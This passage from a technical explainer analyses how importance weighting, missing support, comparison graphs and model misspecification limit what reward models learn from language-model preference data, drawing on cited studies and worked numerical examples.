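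Large weights must also be rare, because the weights are never negative and average exactly 1 over everything the old policy might write. Pairs with a weight of 300 million can therefore make up at most one draw in 300 million. A dataset of a million comparisons would almost certainly contain none of them, even though they might account for much of what the new policy writes. As with the policy that almost never writes a bad response, the weighted average is wrong in almost any single dataset, even though it would be correct if averaged over many repeated collections.

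Policies do not usually shift every token in the same direction. Suppose instead that the new policy's token probabilities differ from the old policy's by about 10%, up or down at random and independently at each position. A common measure of the damage is the effective sample size,

(Σw)² / Σw²,

which is roughly the number of equally weighted judgments that would be as informative. For responses of T tokens, it comes to about e^(−0.01T) of the number drawn. That is 13.5% for 200 tokens and, since the exponent doubles, 1.8% for pairs. Ten thousand comparisons would then be worth about 180. With 1,000 tokens per response, the share for pairs is about two in a billion.

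### Weights in practice

The most direct evidence comes from reinforcement learning, where developers often train on responses from a slightly different policy and want to correct for the difference. *Stabilizing Reinforcement Learning with LLMs* (2025) describes the gradient based on whole-response weights as usually unworkable because of its numerical range and variance. According to *VESPO* (2026), the variance of these weights grows exponentially with response length.

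In *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Barke (2026) study training in which hints help a model find successful answers. Because the hinted model generates the responses, correcting back to the unhinted model requires importance weights. The training framework they used caps the logarithm of each weight at 20, a weight of about 485 million, and weights in their preliminary experiments often reached the cap.

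They also ran a small simulation in which every probability was known exactly. The policy in training initially produced the best responses about 60% of the time, while the policy that generated the data did so with probability 0.00003. With 16 responses per update, over 80% of the runs that reweighted responses from the data-generating policy failed to reach a reward of 0.9. With 256 responses, 5.5% failed. Runs that sampled directly from the policy in training always succeeded, even though the expected update was identical. The weighted runs usually saw none of the best responses. When one did appear, it dominated the update, because a response with probability 0.00003 that appears once in a batch of 16 counts for about 2,000 times its average contribution.

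Kim and Barke's remedy is a program that generates a batch of responses in parallel and tracks each one's weight. When the weights become too uneven, the program copies the high-weight drafts and drops low-weight ones. Under their assumptions, the variance then grows in proportion to length instead of exponentially. But the program needs both policies during generation, and when a developer collects preference data, the policy that the data will help train does not yet exist.

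Most training methods use altered weights instead. *Stable Asynchrony* (2026) explains that systems clip or discard extreme weights and accept some bias as a result. GSPO takes the geometric mean of the token ratios, which *Rethinking Importance Sampling in LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes is no longer the exact correction. If every token is 1% more probable, GSPO's weight is 1.01 at any length, whereas the true weight is 7.3 for 200 tokens and 440 million for 2,000. For reward models, Ackermann and colleagues raise the weights to the power 0.001, which turns 300 million into 1.02.

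It can be sensible to depart from the exact propensities. The error bound that Schnabel and colleagues derive for film ratings implies that overestimating small propensities can help if it reduces variance by more than it adds bias. In their simulations, estimated propensities sometimes gave more accurate results than the true ones. But if developers deliberately move this far from the exact weights, knowing them exactly is less of an advantage over recommender systems than it first appears.

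*Good SFT Optimizes for SFT, Better SFT Prepares for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports more favourable results, with strong performance from plain whole-response weights in supervised fine-tuning, where a model learns to imitate existing responses. The goal there is good performance after training, and weights can help with that even if they don't give an accurate estimate of any average.

*Causal Judge Evaluation* (Landesberg and Narayan, 2025) tested the accuracy of such estimates. It tried to rank five policies on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena, using GPT-5's judgments in place of expensive human ones. The weighted estimates used responses from one logging policy, with probabilities computed by feeding each finished response back through a model. For a clone of the logging policy, every weight should have been 1 and the effective sample size 100% of the data. The effective sample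 size was 26%, so the computed propensities were unreliable even when the policies were the same.

For some of the other policies, the effective sample size was below 1%. Smoothing the weights raised it above 80%, but the smoothed estimates ordered pairs of policies correctly only 47% of the time, which is about chance level. Generating new responses from each policy and scoring them with a cheaper AI judge, calibrated on a small set of the expensive judgments, gave the correct order 94% of the time.

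Landesberg and Narayan explain the failure by looking at where each policy's responses fall. They define a region that contains the 90% of the target policy's responses with the lowest surprisal per token. For the policies that differed meaningfully from the logging policy, only 19% to 49% of the logged responses fell in this region. A low share sets a minimum standard error for any weighted estimate, even if every propensity is perfect, and differences in relative probability within the region raise that minimum further. Smoothing makes the weights more even but doesn't add responses to the region.

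They expect weighting to remain viable for short outputs, for choices among a few tools, and for policies that barely differ. In other cases, they recommend first checking what share of logged responses falls in the target's region, and not relying on logged data alone if that share is below 70%. In their experiments, only nearly identical policies passed. The check uses only texts and token probabilities, so a developer can run it before paying for another judgment.

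## Responses with no chance of being judged

Importance weights can make a few judgments of rare responses count for more, but they have nothing to work with if nobody has judged any response of that kind. This problem is separate from MNAR. MAR concerns whether the chance of recording a judgment depends on the judgment, and positivity only whether that chance is above zero. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore list positivity as an assumption of its own, next to unconfoundedness:

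0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y′ = y′) < 1 for every x, y and y′.

Schweisthal and colleagues make the same separation for systems that write messages, but they require only that the old system can produce any message the new policy would produce.

Data can satisfy MAR without positivity. If a policy cannot generate a certain response, the chance of recording a judgment of it is zero whether or not the rater would approve, so the missing judgment is MAR. But sampling more from the policy will never reveal that judgment. Data can also satisfy positivity without MAR. In the income survey, everyone had at least a 50% chance of answering, but without the age column the missing incomes were MNAR.

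### Fifty responses that never appear

In the example with 100 possible responses, suppose the developer truncates the sampler so that the 50 incorrect responses have probability zero and the 50 correct ones have probability 0.02 each. People would still approve of correct responses 90% of the time and incorrect ones 20% of the time, so the true average over all 100 remains 0.55.

The average approval of judged responses is now 0.9. To estimate the average over all 100 responses, an analyst can weight each judgment by 0.01/0.02 = 0.5, as before, and divide by the number of judgments, which gives 0.45. This is 0.10 too low because it omits the incorrect responses, which make up half of the total and have an approval rate of 0.2. Some analysts divide by the total weight instead, which gives 0.9 again because all the weights are equal. The data don't support the first method's assumption that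 people would reject every unseen response, or the second's that they would approve of unseen responses as often as seen ones.

An analyst who assumes nothing about the unseen half can only say that its approval rate is somewhere between 0 and 1. The overall average is then between

0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.45 and 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.95.

More judgments make the two ends of this range more precise but do not bring them closer together. Each end has a standard error of 0.015 with 100 judgments and 0.00015 with a million, but the range is 0.5 wide in both cases. Only outside knowledge can narrow it. For example, a developer who is confident that people would approve of incorrect responses between 10% and 40% of the time can narrow the range for the average to between 0.50 and 0.65.

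A reward model returns a single score for each incorrect response rather than a range. Because none of these responses appear in the training loss, very different scores could fit the judgments equally well. The score it returns depends on the network's starting weights and on the features that incorrect responses share with correct ones.

### Why unlimited data do not help

Sachdeva, Su and Joachims (2020), in *Off-policy Bandits with Deficient Support*, study this problem in systems such as recommenders and voice assistants. The system receives a request x, picks an action y with a known probability, and logs a reward. A developer then uses the log to choose a new policy π, although the old policy π₀ never took some of the actions that π would take. Let U(x) be the set of actions with probability zero under π₀, and let δ(x, y) be the average reward of an action. The weighted estimate of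 the new policy's reward then has the bias

−E[ Σ π(y|x) × δ(x, y) ], with the sum over the actions in U(x).

The estimate leaves out the reward the new policy would get from unsupported actions. For a uniform policy in the example above, this is 50 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.10. Sachdeva and colleagues also define the support divergence, D(π|π₀), as the total probability that the new policy gives to unsupported actions, which is 0.5 in the example.

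They prove that infinite data may not prevent a bad choice. Suppose rewards lie between r_min and r_max, and the developer picks the policy with the best weighted estimate from a set that includes π₀. For some pattern of rewards, the chosen policy can fall short of the best one by at least

(r_max − r_min) × the largest support divergence in the set.

The proof is easiest to follow when rewards run from 0 to 1. Let every supported action earn 0 and every unsupported action earn 1. The log then contains only zeros, so every policy's estimated reward is 0 and the developer has no reason to replace π₀, which does earn 0. A policy with a support divergence of 0.6 would have earned 0.6.

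The developer can also make the opposite mistake. Sachdeva and colleagues give an example with rewards between −1 and 0, in which a good policy earns −0.1 on average and a bad one earns −0.7. If the bad policy's support divergence is at least 0.6, the developer may choose it even with infinite data. For example, the bad policy could take unsupported actions worth −1 on 60% of requests and supported actions worth −0.25 on the rest. Its weighted estimate would omit the −0.6 from the unsupported actions and equal the good policy's −0.1. Clipping large weights, a common way to reduce variance, would not help because the error is a bias.

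The errors in the two examples are in different directions because plain weighting treats an unsupported action as if its reward were zero. Zero is the worst possible reward on a scale from 0 to 1 and the best possible on a scale from −1 to 0. When Sachdeva and colleagues subtracted 1 from every reward in their experiments, plain weighting chose much worse policies.

Bradley–Terry rewards are especially vulnerable to this because they have no natural zero. Suppose a developer evaluates new policies by weighting a reward model's scores of old responses. Policy A stays within the supported responses and averages 1.0. Policy B has a support divergence of 0.5 and averages 1.5 on the supported half of its responses. The unsupported half adds nothing to B's estimate, so the estimates are 1.0 for A and 0.75 for B. Subtracting 2 from every score doesn't change the reward model's predictions about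 comparisons, but the estimates become −1.0 and −0.25, so B now looks better.

The developer could instead sample from B and use the reward model to score every response, including unsupported ones. In effect, this fills the gaps in the log with predictions. Sachdeva and colleagues show that the resulting bias is the average prediction error over the new policy's actions, with the error on supported actions counted as zero. In the example with 100 responses, if a model predicts an approval rate of 0.3 for incorrect responses and the true rate is 0.2, the estimated average is 0.05 too high. When Sachdeva and colleagues withheld some relevant inputs from the predicting model, the methods that relied on it became substantially less accurate, and those methods have no safeguard against such errors.

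### Probabilities above zero

*Offline Recommender Learning Meets Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (Saito, 2019) points out that propensity weighting requires positivity, meaning that every combination of user and item has some chance of producing a rating. It adds that developers of recommender systems can seldom be sure this holds. An unrated film may have had a small chance of a rating or none at all. A language model's developer can use the sampler's settings and the token probabilities to check whether the policy could have generated a given response.

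If the developer does not truncate the distribution, every response has a positive probability of being sampled, because of the softmax step that Ackermann and colleagues rely on. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) notes that token sequences could in principle go on forever, but that developers cap their length, so the number of possible responses is finite in practice. The importance weight therefore has a largest value, W.

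This is enough for a guarantee in the limit. Ackermann and colleagues bound how far a weighted reward model's expected loss, measured on the new policy's responses, can exceed the lowest loss that any model in its class could achieve. With probability at least 1 − δ, the excess is at most

4W × ℜ_N + W × C × √((2/N) × ln(2/δ)),

where N is the number of comparisons, C is the largest possible loss on one comparison, and ℜ_N measures how well the model class can fit random noise. For ordinary parametric models with bounded weights, ℜ_N shrinks to zero as N grows, so the whole bound does too, however large W is. With deficient support there is no such guarantee.

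But the guarantee requires more data as W grows. To bring the part of the bound that contains C below a tenth of C with 95% confidence, the developer needs about 738 × W² comparisons. If every token in a pair of 200-token responses becomes 1% more probable, the pair's weight is 54, and a W of 54 requires about 2.2 million comparisons. If every token becomes 5% more probable, the requirement is about 7 × 10^19. The bound covers the worst case, so fewer comparisons may be enough, but the theorem does not guarantee it.

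A tiny positive probability can be little better than zero. Suppose the incorrect responses among the 100 have a combined probability of 10^(−9) instead of zero. Infinitely many judgments would give the correct average of 0.55. But a million judgments would almost certainly include no incorrect response, and the weighted estimate would then be 0.45, the same as with zero probability. Raters would have to read about 100 billion responses to get 100 judgments of incorrect ones. At a million responses every 14 weeks, roughly the pace of Llama 2's data collection, that would take about 27,000 years.

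Sachdeva and colleagues offer a test for missing support. They prove that the expected average weight and the support divergence add up to 1, so an average weight well below 1 suggests that the old policy never takes some of the new policy's actions. In the example with probability zero, every weight is 0.5, so the test correctly gives a support divergence of 0.5. Estimating the support divergence to within 0.1 with 95% confidence takes up to 184/p² observations, where p is the smallest positive probability of any action. In their experiments p was at least 0.01, so about 1.8 million observations would suffice. For a response with a probability of 10^(−31), the upper bound is about 10^64 observations.

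With a million judgments, the test would almost always give 0.5 whether the incorrect responses had probability zero or 10^(−9), so it cannot establish whether positivity strictly holds. A developer can still use it to detect that the sample lacks responses the new policy would often generate, which is more useful to know.

Random sampling does not prevent such gaps. Schweisthal and colleagues observe that a text generator's randomness is often local, meaning that repeated draws differ in detail but seldom in overall approach. For example, a policy may generate many wordings of the same advice without ever generating the opposite advice.

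### Chains of comparisons

When the data are comparisons, a chain of them must also link any two responses whose rewards we want to compare, because each comparison reveals only a difference in reward. Suppose raters compare response A with B and response C with D, and their judgments imply that A is better than B by 1 unit and C is better than D by 2. Adding 10 to the rewards of both C and D would fit the judgments just as well, so we cannot tell from the data whether A is better than D. If raters also compare B with C, and C turns out to be better by half a unit, the comparisons link all four responses. Setting B's reward to 0 then makes A's 1, C's 0.5 and D's −1.5, so A is better than D by 2.5 units although nobody compared them.

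Statisticians draw comparison data as a graph, with a point for each response and a line between any two that raters have compared. Han, Luo and Xu (2026) report in *Bradley-Terry model under general comparison graphs* that, for a fixed set of responses, the estimates approach the true reward differences if a chain of lines links every pair and the number of comparisons on every line keeps growing. With limited data, the error for a pair depends on what they call its effective resistance, which is the electrical resistance there would be between the two points if every comparison were a one-unit resistor. Longer chains have more resistance, and extra routes between the same two points reduce it.

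If raters compare each pair of neighbours in a chain of evenly matched responses 100 times, the standard error of the estimated difference is 0.2 for direct neighbours and 0.6 for responses nine links apart. If only one pair connects two large groups of responses, and raters compare that pair 16 times, the standard error of the estimated difference between a response in one group and a response in the other is at least about 0.5, however many comparisons raters make within each group.

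Even a connected graph may not produce usable estimates. Han and colleagues cite a 1957 result by Ford that the best-fitting rewards are finite and unique only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. If correct responses beat incorrect ones in every recorded comparison, the best-fitting reward gap between them is infinite.

Preference data for language models rarely contain chains of comparisons. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) contrasts them with a leaderboard on which people had compared 130 models more than 1.7 million times, an average of over 26,000 comparisons per model. In reward modelling, a response to a given prompt typically appears in only one comparison, so the graph is a collection of separate pairs. A model with an independent score for every response could not determine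 how responses in different pairs compare. It would also put an infinite gap between the two responses in each pair, because one of them won their only comparison.

More comparisons of the same kind would not link the pairs. Pukdee, Balcan and Ravikumar (2026), in *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?*, analyse the Bradley–Terry loss for unlimited data. Apart from a constant, the loss is proportional to the average mismatch between people's true preference probabilities and the model's. Each pair is weighted by how often it occurs in the data, so a pair that never occurs does not affect the loss. If the Bradley–Terry assumption holds, training therefore recovers the right probabilities for the pairs that people compare. The model's predictions for other pairs follow from its assumptions about how rewards relate to each other.

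One of these assumptions is that each response has a single reward. *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?* (2026) compares reward models with general preference models, which can represent cycles in which people prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A. An unrestricted general model estimates every pair separately, so judgments of A against B and B against C provide no information about A against C. The paper finds that with K responses and the same annotation budget, the upper bound on the general model's error is larger by a factor of order √K. The reward model is more accurate because it assumes there are no such cycles.

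### New texts with familiar features

In practice, a reward model links separate pairs through features that responses share. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar work out when this is legitimate. Their first requirement, latent sufficiency, is that a person's reward for a response depends only on certain features of the prompt, z^X, and of the response in the context of that prompt, z^T. The other, latent positivity, is that every combination of these features has some chance of occurring in the data:

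0 < P(Z^X = z^X, Z^T = z^T, Z′^T = z′^T) < 1,

where Z^T and Z′^T are the features of the two responses. If both requirements hold, along with consistency and unconfoundedness, the expected judgment of a pair that nobody has seen equals the average judgment of recorded pairs with the same features.

Truncated sampling gives zero probability to an enormous number of exact strings, but most of these zeros are harmless if the policy can express the same content in the same style with other words. In the example with 100 responses, though, the policy never generates any incorrect response, so latent positivity fails as well. The records contain people's judgments of correct answers but no data on how a mistake would affect those judgments.

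Latent positivity is much weaker than positivity for exact strings, but it is still hard to satisfy. With three yes-or-no features of the prompt and five of each of two responses, there are 2^13 = 8,192 combinations. With 20 features of each response, there are about 8.8 trillion. Some combinations are also inherently rare. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's example is an answer that is both complete and succinct, since a complete answer usually takes some elaboration.

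A reward model may not need data on every combination of features. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar note that their assumptions are sufficient but not strictly necessary for learning preferences. If people dislike errors equally in every subject, a policy's mistakes in history will show how much they would dislike mistakes in arithmetic, even if it makes none. But this works only if subject and error affect preferences separately, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar think the features of prompts and responses rarely do. People want a summary to be more concise than a piece of creative writing, so a model that learned the value of brevity from summaries would overvalue it in stories.

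Kobalczyk and van der Schaar tested what happens when some combinations of features become scarce. They used UltraFeedback, a dataset that scores each response from 0 to 5 for truthfulness and for following instructions. They defined a response's reward as one quarter of its truthfulness score plus three quarters of its instruction-following score, and used this formula to decide which response in each pair won. They then built four training sets of 15,000 pairs that differed in how strongly the two features were correlated, that is, how often the more truthful response also followed instructions better. They trained the reward models on only the texts and the winners.

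They tested each reward model on new pairs with the same correlation as its training set and on pairs in which the two features always conflicted.

| Correlation in training | Training pairs with a conflict | Accuracy at the same correlation | Accuracy on conflicting pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 50% | 69.3% | 64.5% |
| 0.3 | 40% | 68.3% | 62.0% |
| 0.6 | 30% | 67.8% | 59.7% |
| 0.9 | 14% | 67.6% | 57.8% |

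The shares of conflicting pairs are approximate because they come from a formula that Kobalczyk and van der Schaar derive for normally distributed features. Conflicting pairs matter because only they show which feature counts for more. When one response is better on both features, a model will choose correctly whatever positive weights it gives them. Accuracy on test data with the same correlation as the training data hardly fell, because conflicts became rarer in both. A developer who tested the model only on similar data would therefore have missed most of the decline. The correlation in UltraFeedback as a whole is 0.63, close to the value in the third row.

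Every training set still contained some conflicting pairs, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe the result as a statistical problem, caused by near-violations of positivity, that unlimited data could in principle overcome. A formula chose the winners, so the experiment does not measure how large the effect would be with human judgments.

Another of their experiments includes a case with no overlap. It simulates two groups of raters, one judging helpfulness and the other harmlessness, and varies how often each group's prompts match its objective. The original dataset has no judgments of mismatched prompts, so synthetic labels supply them. When half of the 30,000 training examples were mismatched, a simple reward model was correct on 60.0% of mismatched test cases, and a model designed to disregard the type of prompt was correct on 63.7%. With 10% mismatched, the figures were 55.9% and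 58.9%. With none, they were 54.9% and 53.5%, so the second model was more accurate only when its training data included some mismatched examples.

Coarser features make latent positivity easier to satisfy but latent sufficiency harder, as when a single category covers both polite and curt refusals. Schweisthal and colleagues build this trade-off into PolicyLift by penalising its encoder for groups of messages that are rare or that the old system used only in certain contexts. On a benchmark of news headlines, removing the penalty cut the average improvement over the old system from 0.048 to 0.006. On a benchmark of personalised film descriptions, removing it made no clear difference.

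With language models, developers can also ask people to write the missing responses. They first have to notice which kinds are missing, and a feature that never varies in the data is easy to overlook. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend deliberately generating pairs that differ in only one feature. In the example with 100 responses, a developer could devote 50 of 1,000 judgments to randomly chosen incorrect responses. The estimated average over all 100 responses would then have a standard error of about 0.03. Without those 50 judgments, the average could be anywhere from 0.45 to 0.95 given the data.

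## How the generating policy shapes what a reward model learns

If the policy has some chance of generating every kind of response, raters judge every pair they receive, and the developer keeps every judgment, then the data are MAR and positivity holds. But if the reward model's class does not contain people's true rewards, the reward model can give wrong scores to a later policy's responses even with unlimited data.

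If the class of reward models contains people's preferences, the result from Pukdee and colleagues applies, and the fit recovers those preferences for the pairs that raters compare. Another policy that can generate the same pairs would lead to the same answer, though perhaps more slowly. If the class doesn't contain them, the model is misspecified, and the fit settles on the closest approximation. That approximation depends on the policy, because the fit gives more weight to pairs that the policy generates more often.

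### A straight line fitted to a curve

Suppose that the quality of an answer depends only on its length. People like longer answers up to 200 words and then like them less, according to

quality = 4L − L²,

where L is the length in hundreds of words. An answer of 200 words has a quality of 4, and an answer of 400 words has a quality of 0.

A developer fits a straight line to this curve by least squares. If the policy writes answers of up to 200 words, with all lengths equally likely, the best line is 0.67 + 2L, so every extra hundred words seems to add 2 units of quality. If the answers are instead spread evenly between 200 and 400 words, the best line is 8.67 − 2L, and every extra hundred words seems to remove 2 units.

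Each line has a root-mean-square error of 0.3 units on the range it was fitted to and 4.6 units on the other range. The first line predicts a quality of 8.67 for a 400-word answer, when the true value is 0. Collecting more answers of under 200 words would make the estimate of that line more precise, but it would still be a straight line.

The missing judgments are MAR in this example because the chance of recording one depends only on length, which the developer knows. If the developer had included a squared term, either policy's data would have led to the same curve, which would have been correct even at lengths the policy never generated.

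Reward models are far more flexible than straight lines, but the same limit applies to them. Pukdee and colleagues designed two sets of simulated preferences with the same best-fitting rewards, one that fit the Bradley–Terry model and one that did not. As the number of comparisons grew from 128 to 131,072, the average error in predicted preference probabilities fell from 6.9 to 2.8 percentage points for the first set, but only from 10.2 to 6.6 for the second.

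### Two best-fitting reward models

Ackermann and colleagues apply this reasoning to language models. Let L_old(θ) be the expected loss of a reward model with parameters θ on pairs of responses from the policy that generated the preference data. Let L_new(θ) be its expected loss on pairs from a later policy. Each loss has its own minimiser:

- θ_old minimises L_old, so it is the best approximation to people's preferences among the old policy's responses.
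- θ_new minimises L_new, so it is the best approximation among the new policy's responses.

The developer has judgments only of the old policy's responses. As these accumulate, the fitted reward model becomes as good as θ_old on the old policy's pairs. But policy training requires scores for the new policy's responses, and no model in the class has a lower expected loss on those than θ_new. Therefore

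L_new(θ_old) ≥ L_new(θ_new).

The two sides are equal at the start of policy training, when the two policies are the same. They are also equal if the class contains people's true rewards, which would minimise both losses. Ackermann and colleagues assume that the class generally does not contain them, so the two sides usually differ once the policy changes.

More judgments of the old policy's responses do not close this gap, because they only bring the fitted model closer to θ_old. Even with unlimited data, L_new(θ_old) is 21.4 in the answer-length example under squared-error loss, while L_new(θ_new) is 0.09.

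Ackermann and colleagues also derive an upper bound on the gap. It adds the increase in θ_old's loss when the new policy's pairs replace the old policy's to the decrease in θ_new's loss from the same replacement. They write that both terms are positive whenever the policies differ, but only the sum is guaranteed to be nonnegative. The new policy's pairs may be easier to judge, so even θ_old could have a lower loss on them, and the first term would then be negative. A positive upper bound also does not prove that the gap is positive, so the argument depends on the inequality and on the assumption of misspecification.

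The error then carries over to the policy. The policy that scores best under θ_old is generally not the one that scores best under θ_new, so even unlimited judgments and policy training may not produce the best policy. Replacing θ_old with θ_new does not guarantee the best policy either, since θ_new is only an approximation.

*How Neural Reward Models Learn Features for Policy Optimization* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the formula for the optimal policy, which weights the reference policy's responses by e^(r/τ). The average reward error under the optimal policy is therefore an average over the reference policy's responses with the same weights. If τ is 0.1, a response that scores half a unit higher than another gets about 148 times the weight. Fitting the reward model does not give high-scoring responses this extra weight.

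### Covariate shift or MNAR

Ackermann and colleagues call the problem covariate shift under model misspecification. In covariate shift, the inputs change but the relation between inputs and labels stays the same. Here, the new policy generates different texts, but people would judge any given pair as before. The shift would not affect a well-specified model with enough data, and misspecification would matter less if the policy never changed.

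If judgments are MNAR because of the rating stage, the recorded judgments of a given text are unrepresentative. Suppose 60% of people would approve of an answer, and those who approve are twice as likely to leave a record. Then 75% of the recorded judgments are favourable. A more flexible reward model would only learn the 75% more accurately. Weighting by the policies' probabilities would not remove the bias either, because it multiplies the favourable and unfavourable records of this answer by the same number.

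The two diagnoses therefore lead to different predictions and remedies.

| | Misspecified model under covariate shift | Judgments MNAR at the rating stage |
|---|---|---|
| Where the errors appear | Mostly on responses the old policy seldom wrote | Also on responses the old policy often wrote |
| Effect of a more flexible model | Reduces the error, given enough data | Reproduces the error |
| Effect of weighting by policy probabilities | Moves the fit towards θ_new | Leaves the error in place |
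| Useful new judgments | Of the new policy's responses | From raters whose every judgment goes on record |

A developer can test for selection at the rating stage by drawing new responses from the old policy, assigning them to raters and recording every judgment. If the reward model predicts these judgments as well as it predicts held-out data from the original collection, such selection is probably not causing its errors on the new policy's responses. The cause could then be misspecification or too few judgments of the relevant kinds of response. Collecting more judgments of the old policy's responses would eventually fix a shortage of data, as long as that policy can generate those kinds of response, but would not fix misspecification.

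### Refitting on the same judgments

Ackermann and colleagues propose giving each recorded comparison an importance weight and refitting the reward model, without collecting new responses or judgments. Policy training then continues with the new scores until the next refit. In their main experiments, a reward model with eight billion parameters replaced human judges, both to pick the winners in about 278,000 pairs of responses from a fine-tuned language model and to judge the trained policies. One task was summarising Reddit posts, where the win rate was how often a policy's summary beat the dataset's reference summary. For the language model Pythia 1B, standard training with the algorithm PPO had a win rate of 62.9% on average over three runs, and the corrected method with two refits had 73.6%. For Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the win rate rose from 80.5% to 89.6% in a single run. The gains on a chatbot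 task were smaller, from 21.3% to 24.5% for Pythia and from 66.1% to 69.5% for Qwen.

The weights may contribute little to this improvement, because the power of 0.001 leaves them almost equal. A power of 0.03 makes them more uneven, but its win rate in one comparison was 72.2%, slightly below the 74.3% for 0.001. After each refit, the method also replaces the reference policy in the KL penalty with the latest policy, so that the policy can move further from where it started. In a single run with Pythia 1B, this change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%. The full method reached 68.6% with one refit and 71.7% with two.

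A small demonstration in the same paper isolates the mechanism better. The "responses" are points on a plane, the true reward is a bumpy surface, and the reward model is a network with four hidden units, too few to represent the whole surface. The first reward model ranked the initial policy's points well but became less accurate as the policy moved, and the true reward rose and then fell. Refitting with the exact weights made the reward model more accurate around the current policy, and after two refits the policy was close to optimal. This supports the theory in a case where the weights are manageable, but they seldom are for long texts.

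*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) reports a much larger effect on the same summarisation task. Adding the correction to another training algorithm raised the win rate of Pythia 1B from 21.0% to 57.6%, although the second figure comes from one run. The paper describes the correction as retraining the reward model on responses from the current policy, whereas the original method reuses the old responses. If that description is accurate, the gain may come from new data rather than from weighting. The paper's own method, which changes only the policy training, reached 60.0% without the correction.

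Training pairs can also be weighted without using the policies' probabilities. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) starts from a reward model that has learned to use surface cues that predict the preferred response in its training data. The method estimates how giving more weight to each training pair would change the model's loss on different parts of a benchmark. It then calculates a weight for every pair to make the model rely less on those cues, and refits the model. A developer using this method needs a benchmark that reveals the unwanted cues, but does not need to know which policy wrote the responses.

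### Scores that depend on the other responses

A reward model can also be misspecified because it gives each response a single score. *Learning Parametric Distributions from Samples and Preferences* (2025) lists this separately from the case where the true parameters lie outside the range the analyst considers. A larger network may solve the parameter problem, but it still can't represent a cycle in people's preferences if it gives each response one score.

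Such cycles can arise even if each person's preferences are consistent. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which three people rank three responses from best to worst. One ranks them A, B, C; another B, C, A; and the third C, A, B. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A.

Munos and colleagues prove that the best-fitting Bradley–Terry rewards correctly predict each response's average win rate against the policy's own responses. These rewards can still be wrong about particular pairs. Suppose two-thirds of people prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A. If the policy writes B 80% of the time and A and C 10% each, A has the highest average win rate because it usually faces B. The best-fitting rewards are about 0.48 for A, 0 for B and −0.48 for C, so the model predicts that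 A beats C 72% of the time, although only a third of people prefer A to C.

If the policy writes C 80% of the time instead, the rewards are about −0.48 for A, 0.48 for B and 0 for C, so C now ranks above A even though the people and the three responses are the same. The theorem covers all preferences that do not fit the Bradley–Terry model. If the fitted rewards get any pair wrong, some other policy that can generate the same responses would lead to different reward differences.

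Munos and colleagues instead propose training a pairwise preference model, which takes a prompt and two responses and returns the probability that a person would prefer the first. With unlimited data and a network that can represent any preferences, the best prediction for a pair is the share of people who prefer the first response. That share does not depend on how often the policy generates the pair.

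A real preference model may still depend on the policy, because it will be more accurate where it has more data. Even an ideal preference model is independent of the policy only for pairs that the policies can generate. A preference model can also be misspecified. If it could use only the difference in length between two answers, it would make the same mistake as the straight line. And when people's preferences do fit Bradley–Terry, a preference model needs more data than a reward model.

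Another way to remove the dependence on the policy is to decide in advance how much each pair should count. Frauen and colleagues do this to rank language models. They estimate the probability that each model beats each other model, then find the scores that best fit the log-odds, counting every pair equally however often people compared it. In the example with the cycle, this would give A, B and C equal scores under either policy. This method works for a short list of models, but not for long responses that almost never recur.

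The dependence matters most when developers collect data in rounds, because the current policy then generates the reward model's training data, as *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) notes. Munos and colleagues think that a reward model therefore has to be relearned completely in each round, while a preference model can be kept and extended. *Mutual-Taught for Co-adapting Policy and Reward Models* (2025) suggests that developers should still keep the old data. It updates the reward model with comparisons between responses from before and after a policy update. Mixing these comparisons with earlier pairs led to better policies than using either alone, and using only the new comparisons made the reward model slightly worse. A reward model labeled the earlier pairs, so the result does not directly concern human judgments.

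### Unfamiliar responses and harder ones

Researchers usually measure a reward model by its accuracy. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) defines accuracy as the share of held-out pairs in which the preferred response gets the higher score, with ties counting as half.

A reward model may be less accurate on a new model's responses because they differ from its training data or because the pairs are harder to rank. If two responses differ by 2 units of true reward, people agree with the true ranking 88% of the time, but if they differ by half a unit, only 62% of the time. So even a perfect reward model's accuracy would fall from 88% to 62% if a better policy wrote responses that were that much closer in quality. To measure the effect of unfamiliar responses, researchers need to keep the test pairs fixed and change the training data. The inequality above likewise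 compares two reward models on the same policy's pairs.

Pukdee and colleagues trained four simple reward models, each on 10,000 pairs from a different dataset, using the same frozen language model to turn texts into numbers. They tested all four on the same pairs from UltraFeedback, with a larger reward model supplying the correct answers. The model trained on UltraFeedback was right 82.2% of the time, and the one trained on SHP, which consists of comments by Reddit users, was right 78.4% of the time. Two datasets that emphasise safety, PKU-SafeRLHF and HH-RLHF, gave 74.8% and 74.0%. Because the test pairs were the same, their difficulty cannot explain the differences. But the training sets differ in prompts and sources of judgments as well as responses, so the gaps of 4 to 8 percentage points cannot be attributed entirely to the models or people that wrote the responses.

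Pukdee and colleagues also calculated how well each training set constrains a reward model on the test responses. Their measure, connectivity, is low if two reward models can nearly agree on every training comparison and still disagree widely about the test responses. In units of 10⁻⁴, it was 15.1 for SHP, 9.0 for UltraFeedback, 3.3 for HH-RLHF and 0.9 for PKU-SafeRLHF. The two datasets with the lowest connectivity gave the least accurate models. But UltraFeedback, with lower connectivity than SHP, gave more accurate models, which they attribute to larger differences between the rewards models learn from it.

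*RewardBench 2* (2025) had reward models score the same set of answers, which eight language models gave to 977 prompts. Each reward model tended to rank answers from its own base model or model family higher than other reward models did. Reward models trained on preference data from the Tulu project also favoured Tulu models' answers more than reward models trained on another dataset, Skywork, did. The effect of the base model remained when reward models were grouped by training data. Harder responses cannot explain these differences, because every reward model scored the same answers. But the test measures only favouritism, so it does not establish which reward models were wrong.

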